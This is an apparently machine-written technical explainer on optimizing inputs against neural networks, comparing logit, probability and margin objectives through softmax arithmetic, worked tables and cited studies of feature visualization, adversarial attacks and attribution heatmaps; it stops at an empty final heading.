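# Relative and absolute objectives when optimizing inputs against a neural network

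## How an input is optimized against a network, and which score is maximized

In input optimization, a researcher picks one output of a trained neural network and searches for an input that makes that output as large as possible. The best-known use is on image classifiers, where the search produces the image that gets the network's highest score for a label such as "ladybug" or "bell pepper". Researchers also use it on image generators and on language models, where it produces a short text. They do this to find out what a network responds to, and sometimes to build inputs that fool it.

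Optimizing an input requires a score to maximize. The score can measure the target alone or relative to its alternatives. This choice matters because a relative score can rise when the alternatives score lower, even if the target itself has not improved.

### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier performs a long series of arithmetic operations on an image's pixel values to produce one number for each class, called a logit. Training sets the constants in this arithmetic, which are the network's weights. A logit can be negative and has no upper limit, and an image's logits need not add up to a fixed total. The classifier converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum.

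The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* gives an example with three classes, in which a photo gets the logits 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35. Dividing each by their sum, about 13.1, gives probabilities of 21% for cat, 69% for chicken and 10% for dog. The probabilities sum to one and rank the classes in the same order as the logits.

Training measures error with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. If the photo shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37; if it shows a dog, the loss is about 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss over many labelled images.

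### Gradient ascent with the weights frozen

Input optimization turns that arrangement round: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. In the usual recipe the search starts from random noise. The network processes the noise and gives a score for the target. Backpropagation, the algorithm that tells a training run how the loss responds to each weight, here tells the researcher how the score responds to each pixel. That list of sensitivities is the gradient. The researcher adds a small multiple of it to the image, runs the network on the result, and repeats:

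new image = old image + step size × gradient of the score with respect to the image

In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) credit the idea to Erhan, Bengio and others, who named it activation maximization. The search stops when the score passes a threshold or after a set number of steps. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, used 1,000 steps for each picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from an all-zero image instead of noise and added the average training image to the result. The ascent finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest, though the survey reports that different random starts often lead to similar pictures.

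Without any further constraint, the resulting image usually makes no sense to a person. The survey shows one that a classifier labels "bell pepper" but that looks like coloured static. In an earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), the same three researchers, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, started from the average training image plus a little noise and increased an image classifier's softmax probability for a target class until it reached 99.99%. Most of the images were unrecognizable. Their leading hypothesis was that a classifier only has to divide the space of possible images into regions, one per class, and that each region is far larger than the part that real photos occupy. On this account, an image can be deep inside the "lion" region but far from any real photo of a lion.

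Maximizing a score that doesn't depend on competing outputs fails in the same way as maximizing a probability. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) maximized single internal activations of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They raised one activation from its normal range of 3 to 5 up to 14.3, which produced a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and fur. When they started without a plausible initial image, they got high-frequency noise for every channel they tried.

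So the search needs an image prior, meaning anything that keeps the image close to natural ones. In its simplest form the search maximizes the score minus a penalty. There are three main families:

- Penalties subtract something for very bright or dark pixels, or for large differences between neighbouring pixels.
- Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image a little before each step, so that a pattern which works only in one exact position gains nothing.
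- Learned generators are second networks, trained to output realistic images; the search adjusts the generator's input code and never touches the pixels directly.

Many recipes mix these. *SALVE* (2025), for example, starts from noise and combines two penalties with random transformations at every step.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that penalties and transformations, which depend only on the network under study, stop working on large modern classifiers. Generators still produce clear pictures there, but nobody can tell which features come from the classifier and which from the generator. The paper instead treats the image as a sum of waves, fixes the strength of each wave at its average over natural images, and searches only over how the waves line up. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer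 (2025), in *VITAL*, found that this method still fills the picture with repeated patterns, and they replaced maximization with a search for images that match the internal activations of real photos of the class. These differences make scores harder to compare, since a picture's clarity may come from the prior and not from the objective.

### Absolute and relative objectives

An absolute objective is a score computed for the target alone, such as its logit. A relative objective compares the target with alternatives, so it can increase when the alternatives' logits fall, even if the target's logit stays the same. The softmax probability and its logarithm are relative because the softmax denominator depends on every class's logit. The margin is also relative. It is the target's logit minus a rival's, usually the strongest rival's, which for the chicken above is 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2.

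Rival suppression means raising a relative objective by lowering the alternatives' scores instead of raising the target's. A few changes to the textbook's logits show how much the objective can rise this way.

| Change to the photo's logits | Cat | Chicken | Dog | Probability of chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 69% |
| Chicken up by 3 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Cat and dog down by 3 | −2.0 | 2.2 | −2.7 | 98% |
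| Cat and dog down by 3, chicken down by 1 | −2.0 | 1.2 | −2.7 | 94% |

Raising the chicken logit by 3 gives the same probability for chicken as lowering both rival logits by 3, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The chicken's probability has risen by 25 percentage points even though all three logits are lower than at the start.

The central problem with maximizing the probability of "chicken" is that a search can succeed without putting a chicken in the image. It can add beaks and feathers, but it can also add whatever lowers the logits for cat and dog, and the final image may then contain little or no chicken. Both methods can produce the same probability. Simonyan and colleagues gave this as their reason for maximizing the raw class score, and Zhu and Cangelosi gave the same reason twelve years later.

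A search can raise a class's probability by lowering the logits of other classes, but that doesn't show that searches do this in practice. Alongside this standard explanation for why maximizing probability gives worse images, *Feature Visualization* (2017) offers another, that the softmax may simply be hard to optimize through. Some work does use relative scores. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a class's prototype as the image that maximizes the log-probability minus a penalty on the squared size of the pixel values. Simonyan and colleagues had used the same penalty with the logit instead of the log-probability.

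One argument for the relative objective is that maximizing a single logit can also raise the logits of similar classes. In an example from the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, an image that maximizes the "hartebeest" logit is likely to raise the logit for "impala", a similar antelope, perhaps above the hartebeest logit. Such an image shows what hartebeests share with impalas and may miss what sets them apart. A relative score, which includes the other classes' logits, is better suited to finding the distinguishing features.

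Competing classes can also make a relative score harder to raise. In their 2014 experiments, Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images by mutating them at random and keeping the highest-scoring ones. These images got noticeably lower probabilities for cats and dogs than for most other things. The researchers offered two explanations and did not decide between them. One was that ImageNet, the photo collection used to train the classifier, has many breeds of cats and dogs, so an image of one spaniel has to score high for that spaniel and low for all the others. The other was that the network had been trained on more images of cats and dogs and was harder to fool about them.

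Some measurements favour a relative score. *DAM* (2024) generated 3D shapes for classes such as "airplane" by maximizing the logit, the probability or the log-probability. On a measure of how representative and varied the shapes were, with a minimum of 1.0, the log-probability reached 1.781 and the probability 1.134, and the logit also did poorly. However, the log-probability hit the target class in 61.5% of attempts, against 99.7% for the probability. Taking a logarithm preserves order, so probability and log-probability always rank shapes the same way, and both permit rival suppression. The difference in their results must come from how the search proceeds or how the score trades off against the prior. At least some of what goes wrong with probabilities is therefore not caused by rival suppression.

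### Text, generators and preferences

The same choice arises whenever someone optimizes an input against a network's score. For text, the search has to change because a prompt consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed in small steps. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) used the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements. Their program swapped one token at a time in a 12-token prompt, kept the best variants, and repeated this for 300 rounds. They maximized a margin, the logit of a chosen next token minus the highest logit among the other tokens. A penalty on improbable text replaced the image prior. They also had to reject any prompt containing the target word, since the search otherwise tended to repeat it.

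For the target "dog", one result began "canine not running is shown by" and had a margin of 3.24. Raising the margin to 4.62 produced a string of broken words and punctuation, with a perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under the model) of about 18,800, compared with 208 for the first result. A positive margin means that "dog" is the most likely next token, but it doesn't show whether the logit for "dog" rose or the competing logits fell.

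A classifier can also steer an image generator while the image is still forming. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a procedure in which each step pushes the image towards a higher log-probability of the class and towards realistic images in general, and adds a little random noise. Probability theory justifies using the relative score here. The probability of the class given the image, multiplied by the probability of the image, is the joint probability of the two, which is the right quantity for drawing realistic images of that class. The logit has no such interpretation. But the argument depends on the second factor, and if the model of what images look like is poor, little counteracts the classifier's push.

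When a person picks one of two answers, the choice shows which they prefer but not whether either is any good. The usual model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option a score and takes the probability of choosing one over the other to be the softmax of the two scores. In an exercise in *Softmax Regression*, the options are apples and oranges. If apples score 2 and oranges score 1, the model predicts that the person picks the apple 73% of the time, and it predicts the same for scores of −4 and −5. The exercise then adds a third option, choosing neither, with its score fixed at 0. The person now declines both fruits about 9% of the time with the first pair of scores and about 98% of the time with the second. Without an option of that kind, no number of comparisons can show whether the person wants either fruit.

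Developers train language models on comparisons like these, but between answers instead of fruit. Unlike input optimization, this preference training holds the prompts and answers fixed and changes the weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The mathematics of the margin still applies, and the margin can widen while both answers become less probable. Changing the weights can also alter the network's response to every other input, whereas optimizing an image leaves the network unchanged.

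### What could show that rival suppression is the cause

The arithmetic shows only that rival suppression is possible, and the evidence that it actually happens varies considerably in strength. Comparing class images by eye can show that one score gives clearer pictures than another, but not why. The judgement is also informal, because the field still has no accepted metric for how interpretable an image is, as Szokalski and Modrzejewski point out. Experiments that reconstruct known training images, or that steer a generator and measure the output, give numerical results, and they come closer to identifying a cause if they hold everything but the score constant. Contrastive probes, which track the difference between two outputs inside a network, can show what separates a target from one particular rival, but not how strongly the network supports either.

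Logs of preference training give more direct evidence, since they can record the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers separately and so show which of them changed. Tests of reward models and AI judges have a more practical purpose. They check whether the answer with the highest score, or the one that wins its comparisons, is still good after strong selection for high scores or wins.

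## What the mathematics of the softmax allows

The gradient of each score shows how one step of a search changes the logits of the target and its rivals. Below, z and p are the target's logit and softmax probability, and zⱼ and pⱼ are those of class j, where j runs over all classes, including the target.

### The three gradients

The gradient of the logit involves no other class.

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

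log p = z − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Differentiating the last term gives, for each class, its exponential divided by the sum of all exponentials, times the gradient of its logit. That quotient is the class's probability. Hence

gradient of log p = gradient of z − Σⱼ pⱼ × gradient of zⱼ

The sum is an average of all the logit gradients, weighted by probability. A change to the image raises the target's probability only if it raises the target's logit by more than this average. *ECSEL* (2026), a paper on interpretable classifiers, derives the same rule for proportional changes to an input feature.

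The textbook photo from the previous section has probabilities of 21% for cat, 69% for chicken and 10% for dog. Suppose that slightly brightening one pixel raises the cat logit at a rate of 3 and the chicken logit at a rate of 1, and leaves the dog logit unchanged. The average of these rates, weighted by the probabilities, is 0.21 × 3 + 0.69 × 1, or about 1.3. This is more than the chicken logit's rate of 1, so the probability of chicken falls even though its logit rises. A search that maximizes the chicken logit therefore brightens this pixel, while one that maximizes the probability of chicken darkens it.

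The target is part of the average too. Moving its share to the front gives

gradient of log p = (1 − p) × gradient of z − Σ over rivals of pⱼ × gradient of zⱼ

The target's gradient has weight 1 − p, where p is the target's probability. Each rival's gradient is weighted by its own probability, and these weights also add up to 1 − p. The total downward pull on the rivals' logits therefore equals the upward pull on the target's, for any image and any number of classes. The most probable rival gets the strongest downward pull. For the photo, *Softmax Regression* gives an upward pull of 0.31 on the chicken logit and downward pulls of 0.21 on cat and 0.10 on dog.

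A pixel that raises every logit equally has no effect on the probability, however strongly the target's logit responds to it, because the increases cancel in the softmax. Lerma and Lucas (2023) use this case in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* to show how much the gradients of the logit and the probability can differ in which parts of an image they mark as important.

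The probability's own gradient is p times that of its logarithm:

gradient of p = p(1 − p) × (gradient of z − weighted average of the rivals' gradients)

Here the weights are the rivals' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) proposed the expression in brackets as a way to explain why a classifier chose one class over the others, and proved that using it amounts to explaining the probability instead of the logit. The formula also shows that the gradients of p and log p point in the same direction at every image and differ only in length.

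### Saturation

The difference in length still matters. A score saturates if its gradient shrinks towards zero when the probability is close to 0 or 1. The table shows how fast each score rises with the target's logit when the rivals' logits stay fixed.

| Target's probability | Slope of the logit | Slope of the log-probability | Slope of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
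| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The probability saturates near both 0 and 1, while the log-probability saturates only near 1. Most searches begin near 0. If a network with 1,000 classes assigns them all equal probability for an image of noise, the target's probability starts at 0.001, and its gradient is a thousandth as long as that of the log-probability. Maximizing the probability with an ordinary step size therefore hardly changes the image.

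A penalty on the image makes this worse, because the penalty's gradient doesn't shrink along with the score's. In *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2026) studied searches that trade off a class's score against the squared distance from a starting input, using a classifier whose logits are weighted sums of the input's features. When the score is the log-probability, the problem has a single best solution, which a search can reach from anywhere. They report that using the probability instead seems to create a second, useless optimum very close to the starting input, which makes a useful one hard to find.

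In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class probability rounds to exactly 1 once the target's logit leads by about 17, and the computed gradient is then exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran into this problem while attacking classifiers, which means making small changes to a photo so that the classifier mislabels it. One classifier of small photos was so confident in the correct class that the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and the attack made no progress. Dividing all its logits by a constant (they tried 10, 100 and 1,000) restored the gradient and made the attack far more effective, so saturation depends on the scale of the logits, even though that scale doesn't affect which class wins.

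The logit's slope in the table never changes, so a search can keep raising the logit. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that attacks using the logit could raise it past a limit that stopped attacks using cross-entropy. But cross-entropy produced mislabelled images fastest and with the smallest total change to the photo. If the aim is only to change the label, saturation near 1 does little harm, because by then the search has succeeded.

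### A linear example: shared features and strong rivals

Saturation affects how far a search gets, while the score's direction determines which image is best. A very small classifier can show the difference. Its input is two numbers, a and b, with a² + b² = 1, so no score can grow just because the input gets larger. It has two classes, and each logit is a weighted sum of a and b. With target weights (3, 1), for example, the target's logit is 3a + b.

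| Target and rival weights | Score maximized | Best input (a, b) | Target's logit | Rival's logit | Target's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | Logit | (0.95, 0.32) | 3.16 | 2.53 | 0.65 |
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | Probability | (0, 1) | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) and (4, 0) | Logit | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 2.83 | 0.20 |
| (1, 1) and (4, 0) | Probability | (−0.95, 0.32) | −0.63 | −3.79 | 0.96 |

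In the upper half of the table, a supports both classes equally and only b distinguishes them. Suppose the classes are chicken and duck, a measures feathers and b measures a red comb. Maximizing the chicken logit gives mostly feathers with a little comb, and the classifier assigns chicken a probability of only 65%. Maximizing the probability gives a comb and no feathers. The 3a term cancels in the softmax because it appears in both logits, so feathers don't change the probability and only use up length that could go to the comb. The probability is higher, but the chicken logit drops from 3.16 to 1.

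In the lower half, a counts four times as much for the rival as for the target. Maximizing the probability pushes a to a strongly negative value, which lowers the target's logit somewhat and the rival's much more. The target's probability reaches 0.96 even though its logit ends at −0.63, below the 0 of a blank input, so the high probability comes entirely from suppressing the rival. Maximizing the logit also works badly here, because the classifier assigns the resulting input to the rival.

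With two classes, the target's probability rises fastest in the direction of the target's weights minus the rival's. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada proved that the best input under their distance penalty always lies in that direction from the starting point, and the strength of the penalty determines only how far.

The same rule shows when the target's logit must fall. A small move along the difference of the weights changes the target's logit in proportion to

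(squared length of the target's weights) − (dot product of the target's and rival's weights)

For the weights (1, 1) and (4, 0), the target's logit changes at a rate of 2 − 4 = −2 and the rival's at 4 − 16 = −12, so the rival's falls six times as fast. The target's logit can fall only if the rival's weights are longer than the target's and point partly the same way, which means the rival must respond more strongly than the target to something that supports both. In a deep network, the formula holds for one small step, with the two logits' gradients in place of the weights.

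Training doesn't always produce such a rival. *Softmax Regression* includes an exercise to show that gradient descent on a two-class softmax classifier never changes the sum of the two classes' weights. If both start at zero, they remain negatives of each other, so any change to the input that raises one logit lowers the other by the same amount. Maximizing the logit and maximizing the probability then give the same input. With many classes, training fixes only the sum over all of them, so two similar dog breeds can share large weights.

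### A density example: certainty far from the data

The linear example kept the input at a fixed length. Without such a limit, a probability can keep rising long after the input stops resembling anything in the data, even if no classifier could make fewer errors.

Suppose each data point is a single number x from one of two equally common classes. The left-hand class follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and the right-hand class one with mean +1, both with variance 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the right-hand class depends on its log density minus that of the left-hand class. This difference is ((x + 1)² − (x − 1)²)/2 = 2x, so the probability is the sigmoid of 2x, or 1/(1 + exp(−2x)).

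| x | Probability of the right-hand class | Its density, relative to its peak | Rival's density, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.9975 | 0.135 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.0003 | 0.00000002 |

The most typical member of the right-hand class, at x = 1, gets the lowest probability in the table. At x = 5 the classifier assigns that class a probability close to 1, which is correct because a point found there almost surely belongs to it. But such points are very rare in the class. Between x = 1 and x = 5 the class's density falls by a factor of about 3,000, and the probability rises only because the other class's density falls faster, by a factor of about 9 million.

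No x maximizes the class probability, whereas the class density is highest at x = 1. Maximizing a logit would also lead to x = 1 if the logit were the logarithm of the class density. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) proposes reading logits this way, but training need not produce such logits, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding the log-density of the data as a whole to the log-probability also puts the maximum at x = 1, and guided image generators rely on this.

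Because the probability saturates, its slope falls from 0.21 at x = 1 to 0.005 at x = 3 and less than 0.0001 at x = 5, so a search with a fixed step size and a limited number of steps never gets far from the data. The same search would go much further with a score that does not saturate.

### The margin test

Saturation and rival suppression could each explain why maximizing a probability gives worse images than maximizing a logit. Comparing the two scores can't show which explanation is right, because the logit has neither problem.

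A margin has only one of them. It is relative, but it doesn't saturate: it rises by 1 whenever the target's logit rises by 1, at any probability. The two explanations therefore make different predictions:

- If saturation is the trouble, a margin should cure it, and the images should be about as good as those made with the logit.
- If rival suppression is the trouble, a margin should not cure it. It could even make the images worse, since nothing slows the search down.

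With two classes, the test is exact because the probability is the sigmoid of the margin, so the same input maximizes both. Maximizing the margin would reproduce the probability rows of the linear example. In the density example, the margin between the two log-densities is 2x, so its slope is the same however far x is from the data.

With more classes, the margin and the probability match less closely, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a case in which they disagree. Suppose there are 1,000 classes. One input gives the target slightly more than 0.1% and each of the 999 rivals slightly less. Another gives the target just under 50% and a single rival just over 50%. The margin is positive for the first input and negative for the second, but the target's probability is about 500 times higher for the second. Optimizing a margin could therefore produce different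 images from optimizing a probability, for reasons unrelated to saturation.

The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), avoid this difficulty. Their gradient is the probability's gradient divided by p(1 − p), which removes the shrinking factor and keeps the direction the same at every image. It equals the gradient of the target's logit minus the weighted average of the rivals' logit gradients. The log-odds also rank all images in the same order as the probability. For the textbook photo, the log-odds are 0.80 and the margin is 1.2. The difference between the two can't exceed the natural logarithm of the number of rivals, which is 6.9 for 999 rivals.

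A researcher can also maximize the probability but rescale its gradient to a fixed length at every step. If there is no penalty and each step depends only on the current gradient, maximizing the probability, the log-probability or the log-odds then produces the same sequence of images until rounding errors make them differ. Any remaining difference from the images produced by maximizing the logit must come from the direction of the steps.

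Evidence close to this test already exists for one task, targeted attacks on image classifiers. The attacker alters a photo slightly so that one classifier reports a chosen wrong class, then checks whether the altered photo also fools a different classifier. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that under cross-entropy the margin soon levelled off at around 10, and further steps did little to help the attack on the second classifier. Dividing the logits by a constant, such as 5 or 20, before applying the softmax kept the score relative, but the margin continued to grow and the attacks worked better than earlier methods. A follow-up, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), found that another way of rescaling the logits worked better than maximizing the target's logit.

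For these attacks, then, the problem was saturation rather than the comparison with rival classes. But an attack counted as successful if it fooled a second classifier, which an image can do without looking anything like the target. For class images, *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) suggests that the problem may also lie in the optimization rather than in the rivals' logits.

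### Which route is cheaper in a real network

Maximizing the target's softmax probability pushes the target's logit up as strongly as it pushes the rivals' logits down in total. How far each logit then moves depends on how it responds to the pixels, which is learned in training. If one small patch of texture lowers all the likely rivals, suppressing them is easy. If the rivals depend on the same shapes as the target, it may be easier to raise them all and raise the target slightly more. One can tell these cases apart by recording the separate logits during a search, but not from the softmax formula.

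Weng and colleagues kept such a record, averaged over 50 altered photos, for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Under cross-entropy, the logits of the target and its two strongest rivals all rose quickly in the first few steps, so there was no rival suppression while the probability was climbing. Once the margin had levelled off, all three logits fell together, which didn't widen the margin. Maximizing the logit instead raised the target's logit throughout, but also raised the rivals' considerably. These searches began from real photos and could change each pixel only slightly, so a search that starts from noise and can change pixels freely might behave differently.

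Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, found networks in which the other route dominates. They studied attacks that try to make any wrong class overtake the correct one, so the margin is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct class's logit. An attack can raise the first or lower the second, and the margin's gradient combines both effects. In their one-dimensional illustration, an input starts at 0 and can move anywhere between −2 and +2. Lowering the correct class's logit has the steeper slope, so the attack moves the input to +2, where the correct class still wins, even though it would have succeeded at −2.

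They then measured, on 1,000 test photos, how unequal the two pulls were at pixels where they conflicted. The pulls were far more unequal in some networks trained to resist attacks than in an ordinary network. In four of five such networks, an attack that only raised the wrong class's logit succeeded more often than one that used the whole margin, because the steeper pull, towards lowering the correct class's logit, had been misdirecting the whole-margin attack. In the fifth, which was trained with the standard form of this method, using the whole margin worked better than using either part alone. Ma and colleagues say one of the main causes of the imbalance is label smoothing, which trains a network to give the correct class a probability slightly below 100%.

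## Why a logit is not an absolute measure either

A logit has no fixed zero. Adding the same amount to all of a network's logits leaves every probability unchanged, and that amount can differ from one image to the next. Recording the separate logits during a search therefore doesn't settle whether the target's score rose or its rivals' scores fell. A logit is absolute in the sense that its formula leaves out the rivals, but which image has the highest logit depends partly on the shared amount, which has no effect on how the network classifies.

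### Adding the same function to every logit

Adding 5 to each of the textbook photo's logits multiplies every exponential by about 148. This factor cancels in the division, so the probabilities don't change. This property of the softmax is called shift invariance.

In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the added amount need not be a constant. It can be any function g(x) of the image x:

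new logit of class i = old logit of class i + g(x)

For any one image, g(x) is a single number, so the probabilities and the cross-entropy loss stay the same, and so do their gradients. The gradient of each logit does change:

gradient of the new logit = gradient of the old logit + gradient of g

Since g can be any function, the logit can have any gradient. Suppose g(x) is 100 times the brightness of the top-left pixel. The altered network classifies every image as before, but a search that maximizes its chicken logit now mainly changes that pixel. A search that maximizes the probability of chicken, or the chicken logit's margin over the cat logit, produces the same image as it did on the original network.

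Training doesn't remove g, because the loss doesn't depend on it, but training may keep g small. In the last layer of a deep network, as in a linear classifier, plain gradient descent leaves the average of the classes' weights at its initial value. Initial weights are usually small and random, so they nearly cancel when averaged over 1,000 classes. The average logit should therefore stay small unless the features feeding the last layer become very large. This may be one reason logits work better in practice than the theory predicts. But when the average logit is small, the target's logit is close to the target's logit minus that average, which is a relative score.

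A score built from logits that stays the same when any g is added to all of them can depend only on the differences between them, so it can't ignore the rivals. The difference between two logits, a common measure in studies of language models, is one such score. A reward model's scores have a similar free constant.

Shift invariance also makes rival suppression harder to diagnose. Raising the chicken logit by 3 gives the same result as lowering both of its rivals by 3, except that every logit is 3 higher. So two networks that agree on every probability could produce the same image from the same search, even though the target logit rises in one and the rival logits fall in the other. The logits that Weng and colleagues recorded for ResNet-50 describe that network as trained. Concluding from them that an image contains more or less of the target requires some reason to think that the network's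 logits track the target's presence.

### Logits as log-densities

One way to give logits such a meaning is to treat them as the logarithms of densities. Srinivas and Fleuret take this reading from earlier work, including that of Grathwohl and colleagues (2020), who called the result a joint energy-based model. It defines

density of image x together with class i = exp(logit of class i) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the densities add up to 1 over all images and classes. The sum has too many terms to compute, but Z is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the gradient with respect to the image. Dividing an image's density for one class by its total over all classes gives the softmax probability, so this interpretation is consistent with the classifier's outputs.

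If all classes are equally common, each logit is the log-density of images within its class, plus a constant. Maximizing the logit then leads to a mode (a peak) of that density, which is the network's most typical image of the class. Srinivas and Fleuret note that adding random noise at each step would turn the search into a standard method for sampling from the density. They describe class visualization with image priors and random shifts as a biased version of that method.

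The joint density is the product of two factors, the probability of the class given the image and the density of the image. Adding g(x) to every logit doesn't change the first factor but multiplies the second by exp(g(x)), up to a new normalizing constant Z. Ordinary training fits only the first factor, although the location of the mode depends on both.

The density example from the previous section shows how much this can matter. Its classes were centred on −1 and +1, and the probability of the right-hand class was the sigmoid of 2x. Any two logits that differ by 2x give that probability. Here are three such pairs:

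| Right-hand logit | Left-hand logit | Where the right-hand logit is highest | Probability of the right-hand class there |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | −x | Nowhere; it rises without limit | Approaches 1 |
| −(x − 1)²/2 | −(x + 1)²/2 | x = 1 | 0.88 |
| x − (x + 4)²/2 | −x − (x + 4)²/2 | x = −3 | 0.002 |

For every x, the three classifiers give the same probabilities, and they have the same loss. Only the second has logits that match the true log-densities, and maximizing its right-hand logit finds the most typical member of the class. Maximizing the first classifier's right-hand logit sends x to infinity, as maximizing the margin does. Maximizing the third's leads to a point deep among the members of the other class, where the classifier gives the target a probability of 0.2%.

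### Testing whether better densities give better gradients

Ordinary training doesn't rule out the third kind of classifier, yet the logits of real networks have fairly well-behaved gradients, which often highlight the object in a photo. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that the implicit density of a real network happens to resemble the true density of the data. If so, improving the resemblance should improve the gradients, and reducing it should make them worse.

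To test this, they trained ResNet-18, a small relative of ResNet-50, in four ways on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photos in 100 classes. The first network had ordinary training. The second added score matching, a term that pushes the gradient of the network's log-density towards that of the data. In effect, this makes the correct class's logit flat at each training photo and curved downwards on all sides, as at a peak. The third added a term they called anti-score-matching, which pushed the curvature the opposite way. The fourth added only a penalty on large gradients.

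They then started from random inputs and used gradient ascent to maximize class logits. They used a separately trained classifier to check whether each resulting image belonged to the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on test photos | Optimized images that the second classifier recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on long gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |
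| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

None of the images looked realistic, but those from the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks were smoother and less noisy.

Two other measurements supported the same conclusion. When Srinivas and Fleuret added random noise to photos, the ordinary network's implicit density went up, so noisy photos were more typical than real ones according to its logits. Score matching and the gradient penalty both reduced this fault. Srinivas and Fleuret also used each network's gradients to pick the least important pixels of a photo, replaced those pixels with the photo's mean value and measured the remaining accuracy. Accuracy stayed highest with gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks, and was lowest with gradients from the anti-score-matched network. Even the ordinary network stayed more accurate when the pixels were picked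 using the two better networks' gradients instead of its own.

The experiment supports the claim that accuracy is a poor predictor of how useful a logit is to maximize. The four accuracies lie within six percentage points of one another, while recognition of the optimized images ranges from 16% to 80%. The experiment is weaker evidence that the density explains this difference. The gradient penalty, which wasn't designed to fit a density, did better than score matching, which also penalizes large gradients. Smoothness alone might therefore explain much of the improvement. Score matching is also sensitive to its settings. Of the 20 combinations that Srinivas and Fleuret tried, the best reached 85.64% recognition, but seven did worse than ordinary training. Retraining changed the networks' probabilities as well as their logits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of g.

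It also doesn't explain why the ordinary network reached 59% when its loss places no constraint on the density of images. Srinivas and Fleuret mention one possibility, that the usual training algorithm itself tends to produce short gradients.

They advise against using logit gradients to explain a classifier's decisions, but they show in an appendix that the gradient of a relative score isn't reliable either. Suppose someone adds a fine ripple to the loss, 0.001 × sin(10,000 × the brightness of one pixel). The loss changes by at most 0.001, but its gradient at that pixel can change by as much as 10. Unlike g, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged, the ripple alters them slightly.

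### A network with misleading heatmaps

Most direct comparisons of logits and probabilities come from work on heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that affect a score. A heatmap uses the same gradients as input optimization, but it describes an existing photo instead of producing a new image.

Grad-CAM, one of the best-known methods, uses a late layer of the network. Each channel in that layer forms a coarse grid over the photo and responds to different features. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the average gradient of the chosen score with respect to that channel, sums the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero. The score can be a logit or a probability.

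Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built a network that exploits shift invariance. They started from VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and summed all the channels at the top-left position of its last pooling layer. They then multiplied this sum by 10 and added the result to every logit, which left the probabilities unchanged for every image.

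With the original network, the logit heatmap for "soccer ball" marks the ball, but with the altered network it marks the upper left corner of the photo. The heatmap for "maze", which had marked the lines painted on the grass, moves to the same corner, and so does the one for a dog in another photo. The heatmaps made from probabilities all stay where they were. Further training wouldn't repair the logits, because the added term doesn't change the loss. Lerma and Lucas warn that someone could put such a network in a public repository, where its unchanged outputs would make the alteration hard to notice.

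They built this network deliberately and don't show that ordinary training ever produces one like it, though they consider it conceivable. They do show that no test of a classifier's outputs can verify its logits. Maximizing any class logit of the altered network would probably produce an image with its strongest features in the top left corner.

### Evidence for a class and evidence against its rivals

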